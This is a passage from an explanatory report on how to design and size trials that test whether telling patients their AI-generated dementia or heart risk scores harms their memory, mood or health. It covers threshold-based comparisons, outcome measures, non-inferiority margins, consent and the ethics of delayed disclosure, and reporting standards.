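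Low uptake weakens such trials further. Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*, used a different record-based tool to identify people likely to have undiagnosed dementia, 3,417 in one American health system and 1,271 in another. They randomised the patients' doctors and offered one group's patients a visit to assess their memory. About 30% of those offered a visit completed it. If only 30% of a group learn anything, the average effect across the group is only 30% as large, and a trial needs about 11 times as many people to detect it. Uptake was also much lower among Black and Asian patients, so the trial will provide the least evidence about a group in which REVEAL-SCAN found tentative signs of more harm.

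### Patients on either side of an alert threshold

Researchers can sometimes study the effects of alerts without randomising anyone. If a hospital sends an alert whenever a score reaches a fixed level, researchers can use the method that economists used at the diabetes cutoff.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared hospital patients just above and just below the alert threshold on a score from Epic, which estimates from 0 to 100 how likely a patient is to deteriorate. When the score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor got an alert and went through a checklist together. Emergencies such as a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold than just below it (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The interval included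 zero when the researchers also compared patients more than nine points from the threshold.

They also ran the comparison on scores that the hospital had calculated silently, before the alerts began or in wards without them. They found no significant jump at 65, which is consistent with the alerts causing the difference. A company with an archive of undisclosed scores could run this check cheaply.

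A threshold rarely determines exactly who gets treated. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* uses the example of British doctors who should prescribe a statin when a patient's ten-year risk passes 20%, though some prescribe it below that threshold and others don't prescribe it above. Researchers can account for this by dividing the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in treatment. If an alert raises the share of people who learn their score from 30% to 80%, and distress rises by five percentage points at the same threshold, then learning the score raised distress by ten percentage points among people who learned it because of the alert.

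The estimate applies only to people near the cutoff. It might show how an alert affects someone with a 20% risk but not someone with a 60% risk, who may have more reason to be upset. *The role of education in health policy reform outcomes* adds that results showing no effect are hard to interpret. There may also be few people near the cutoff. *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* used this design to test disclosure to clinicians. Researchers wrote to a patient's doctor only if the patient's depression score reached 10, and only 52 patients had scores that high.

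The design is well suited to slow harms because researchers don't have to withhold anything for the study, so they can examine decisions made long ago. *The effect of population-based blood pressure screening on long-term cardiometabolic morbidity* compares Germans just above and below the cutoff for high blood pressure. Only those above it received a diagnosis and a letter urging them to see a doctor. Researchers can track illnesses and deaths among such people for much longer than in a delayed-start trial.

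### What to measure and when

A study's outcome measure has to match its question. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example that a trial showing AI-written medical summaries save time doesn't establish that they are safe. Similarly, a trial that counts new dementia diagnoses can't determine whether learning one's risk is harmful.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
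|---|---|---|
| Disease | Deaths, advanced disease, or diagnoses by a panel that doesn't know who learned their score | Clinicians who know a score look harder and find more |
| Memory and thinking | Standard tests by an assessor who doesn't know who learned their score | The participant mentions the result during the test |
| Distress | Questionnaires about the result and about mood in general, from six weeks onwards | A call in the first week can't show whether distress lasts |
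| Severe reactions | Hospital and death records | People in a crisis may stop answering questionnaires |
| Treatment | Drugs started and stopped, scans, biopsies, refusals of care | More care may not be better care |
| Insurance and work | Yearly questions about applications, refusals, prices and jobs | People who expect a refusal may never apply |

Such lists often omit stigma. *Improving Early Dementia Detection Among Diverse Older Adults With Cognitive Concerns*, a protocol for a dementia-screening trial, reports that an earlier trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or quality of life between screened and unscreened people, but states that the risk of harms such as stigma is unknown.

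Researchers should measure everyone before disclosure so that they can compare changes as well as final scores. Testing memory at about six weeks would detect a dip like the one in REVEAL-SCAN, and tests at six months, a year and two years would show whether it fades. Both groups must take the same tests equally often, because people improve with practice.

The order of tasks at each visit also matters. Many distress questionnaires ask people how often they think about their result, which reminds them of it. If Barber and colleagues are right that a reminder can unsettle people who know they carry a risk gene, giving such a questionnaire before the memory test could lower scores in the informed group only. Researchers should give the memory tests first, in an order randomised and balanced between the groups.

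Telling participants that the study tests whether bad news harms memory could produce the effect or make some of them try harder to disprove it. They still have a right to know what they are joining. Researchers could fairly describe the study as following people's health, memory and mood after they learn their risk or while they wait to learn it, then give a full explanation at the end. They could also randomly assign some participants at one visit to hear a reminder of their score just before the tests, which would separate the effect of knowing a score from the effect of thinking about it at the time.

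Researchers should analyze high and low scorers separately, because opposite effects in the two groups can cancel out. Suppose 10% of people get a high score and lose 0.2 standard deviations on a memory test, while the other 90% feel reassured and gain 0.02. The average change is 0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 0.02 = −0.002, which no trial of realistic size could distinguish from zero. Researchers should specify both comparisons in advance, since otherwise they could pick whichever group gave the more interesting result.

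### How many people a trial needs

For an outcome such as a memory score, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a difference of 0.2, n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people per group. Halving the difference to 0.1 quadruples the number to about 1,570.

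If only high scorers matter, all 780 people must be high scorers. If 10% of people score high, researchers have to score about 7,800 to find them. If 40% decline, as in St. Louis, researchers have to invite 13,000, before allowing for dropouts. WeSHARE randomised 147 people in total.

Rare harms are far harder to detect. If a severe reaction normally happens to 1 in 1,000 people and disclosure doubles the rate, a trial with 390 people per group would expect 0.4 cases among people not told their scores and 0.8 among those told. There would probably be at most one case in total. Detecting the doubling with 80% power would take about 23,500 people per group, and if only high scorers were at risk, researchers would have to score 470,000 people to find enough of them. Increases in common diseases are easier to detect but still require large trials. Detecting a rise in heart attacks from 20% to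 22% takes about 6,500 people per group.

No single trial of questionnaires and clinic visits will be that large, so evidence on severe reactions will have to come from pooled trials and population-wide health records. Companies that send scores to millions of people could collect this evidence quickly by randomizing when each user first receives a score, if they can link users to hospital records with permission.

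### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

A wide margin lets a small trial succeed but leaves more room for real harm. The clinic described earlier looks more closely at anyone who scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below average on a memory test. The last column below shows how many more healthy people would fall below that cutoff if disclosure lowered scores by the full margin.

| Margin, in standard deviations | High scorers needed per group | People to score if 10% are high scorers | Extra healthy people per 1,000 with a low result |
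|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | about 230 | about 4,600 | 41 |
| 0.20 | about 390 | about 7,800 | 30 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 | about 31,400 | 14 |

These group sizes assume that disclosure does no harm. If it does a little harm, the trial needs more people to show that the harm stays within the margin.

A trial can meet its margin and still find harm, and WeSHARE came close to doing so on depression scores. *No evidence of cognitive or psychological impact* reports a difference of 0.7 points between the early and late groups among people with raised amyloid, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.3. Higher scores mean more symptoms, so the result leans towards harm and is borderline significant. The trial passed easily because the researchers defined important worsening as more than four points, about three times the top of the interval. It would have failed with a margin of one point. A margin that makes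 sense for diagnosing depression in one patient is probably too loose for an average, since an average rise of one point could mean that one person in ten got worse by ten points.

### Deception, delay, consent and stopping

Deceiving people about their genes for an hour and then explaining is defensible, because the false belief can do little harm in that time. Letting someone believe for six months that they will probably develop dementia would be very hard to justify, because they might make a will, sell a house or tell their children. Researchers who give participants false results should therefore exclude people with serious anxiety or depression and explain the deception on the same day.

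Withholding a true result is easier to justify when little can be done about the risk. In the earlier calculation, telling 1,000 people like Tom about their 15% heart risk prevented between 11 and 19 heart attacks over ten years. Delaying disclosure by a year might lead to one or two more heart attacks per 1,000 people, which is too many if the answer to the trial's question is already fairly clear. A trial of heart scores could instead compare two ways of telling people. PROACT 3 delays polygenic results only for people whose score is not high, who lose less by waiting.

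Researchers can keep the invitation from revealing a result by inviting everyone before they compute any scores. But people in the untold group will still know that a score exists and may worry about it. To address this, researchers could add clinics where nobody receives an invitation and see only anonymous records from them. Boustani and colleagues had permission to use records without individual consent. For a dementia forecast, using records this way conflicts with the rule of computing only the scores that patients accept. And if the records are truly anonymous, nobody can warn a patient whose score suggests something urgent.

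The cancer trial's ethics board waived consent because it judged that the prompts posed minimal risk. Telling healthy people their chance of dementia probably carries more than minimal risk, so researchers should ask each person for consent, even when they randomise whole clinics.

A trial also needs rules for stopping early. If disclosure had no effect, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that the first six severe reactions would all occur among people who had learned their score. A committee that waited for that much statistical evidence would let six people come to serious harm before acting. It would be better to investigate each case as it happens and pause disclosure if two or three seem to have been caused by learning the score. If regulators approve a preventive drug during the trial, researchers should immediately offer everyone in the waiting group their score.

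### One trial of an AI dementia score

Suppose a company has a model that estimates ten-year dementia risk from ordinary health records. A trial in 80 primary care clinics could test the effects of disclosing its scores to patients.

The model first runs silently on anonymous records for six months. Researchers use older records to check that its estimates are calibrated, including in each large ethnic group, and define a high score as one in the top 10%. They then invite 20,000 patients aged 65 and over who have no diagnosis of dementia. The invitation explains that the trial will estimate each person's risk, and that they may learn it soon or in two years. If 60% accept, the model scores 12,000 people, and 1,200 receive high scores.

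The trial then randomly assigns half of the clinics to show scores to clinicians. Within every clinic, it randomly assigns half of the high scorers and half of the low scorers to learn their own scores, with an explanation and the offer of a conversation. The other patients have agreed to the delay, which strengthens the clinic's legal case for not releasing their scores at once. If they change their minds and ask, staff tell them truthfully, and the analysis keeps them in their original group.

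All 1,200 high scorers and 1,200 randomly chosen low scorers take memory tests before disclosure and then at six weeks, six months, one year and two years. The testers don't know what each participant has been told. Participants fill out mood questionnaires after the memory tests, and the researchers ask them once a year about insurance and work. For the other 9,600 people, the researchers rely on health records, which show prescriptions, scans, psychiatric admissions and deaths.

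The main comparison is between the memory scores of told and untold high scorers after one year, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. If 15% drop out, about 510 people remain in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations even if one in ten untold people finds out early. If clinics differ about as little as in Indianapolis, there are also enough people to compare clinicians who see the scores with those who don't. But the trial could detect a combined effect of telling both high scorers and their clinicians only if it were about 0.35 standard deviations or more.

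The trial might also be inconclusive. If disclosure lowers scores by 0.1, the size of WeSHARE's estimate, the trial would have only about a one in three chance of showing that the loss is within the margin. It could also miss an increase in severe reactions. If 1 person in 1,000 has one each year and disclosure doubles that rate, there would be about 24 cases over two years among the 6,000 people told and 12 among those not told. The trial would detect that difference about half the time. If all the extra harm fell on the 600 high scorers who were told, there might be only one extra case, too few to distinguish from chance.

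### When the developer updates the model

By the time the results of such a trial came out, the company would probably have a newer model. *Just Trial Once* (2025) warns that better average accuracy doesn't justify replacing the model in a trial, since the new one may be more accurate overall but worse for an important group. Some of the evidence may still apply to the new model. If it gives a patient the same score as the old one and is about as accurate overall, disclosing that score should have much the same effect.

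For patients whose scores change, researchers need a further assumption. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) assumes that patients do no worse with a model that predicts correctly than with one that predicts wrongly. That assumption is reasonable when a model helps a doctor spot a disease, but it may be false for disclosure, because someone who will develop dementia in nine years could be happier with an incorrect low score than a correct high one. A company that makes its dementia model more accurate might therefore need new evidence about distress, even if its evidence about treatment still holds.

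### Reporting standards and registered trials

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, covers much of what a reader needs to know about the model. It asks researchers to give the algorithm's version, explain how they chose and handled its input data, describe its output and how it was used in decisions, and report any analysis of its errors. SPIRIT-AI makes similar requests of trial protocols. Neither was designed for nocebo-like harm. Because harm from an accurate score is not a model error, researchers could complete the checklist without measuring it. They would also need to report who saw the score, when and in what words, and give the outcomes for high and low scorers separately.

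No trial registered by late 2026 appears to combine an AI risk score, random disclosure to patients and a broad set of harms. The Indianapolis trial has an AI score and a comparison group whose scores are hidden, but it measures diagnoses. PROACT 3 randomly delays disclosure of a risk score, but the score is polygenic and the outcome is cardiovascular health. *Protocol for a pragmatic stepped wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* describes a trial that uses the two-by-two design to prompt women with very dense breasts, their clinicians, both or neither about an MRI. This design could serve as a template for testing the disclosure of mammogram risk scores, though density is a finding on the scan, not a forecast.

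The registered studies of disclosing Alzheimer's results are mostly small or have no comparison group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Amyloid and Tau Results* lists 240 people in Wisconsin, all of whom learn their results in a single group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Share D Stage II Alzheimers Risk Disclosure Protocol Piloting* lists 20 people, without randomisation. The largest step forward may be a Washington University project led by Sarah Hartz, who also worked on WeSHARE. NIH's *Returning AD biomarker Results to Community Dwelling Older Adults* describes its randomised non-inferiority trial of sending biomarker results directly to older people in the community, which is funded until August 2029. The project aims to recruit beyond the usual research volunteers, but it tests a way of delivering results, so it may not show how people would have fared without them.
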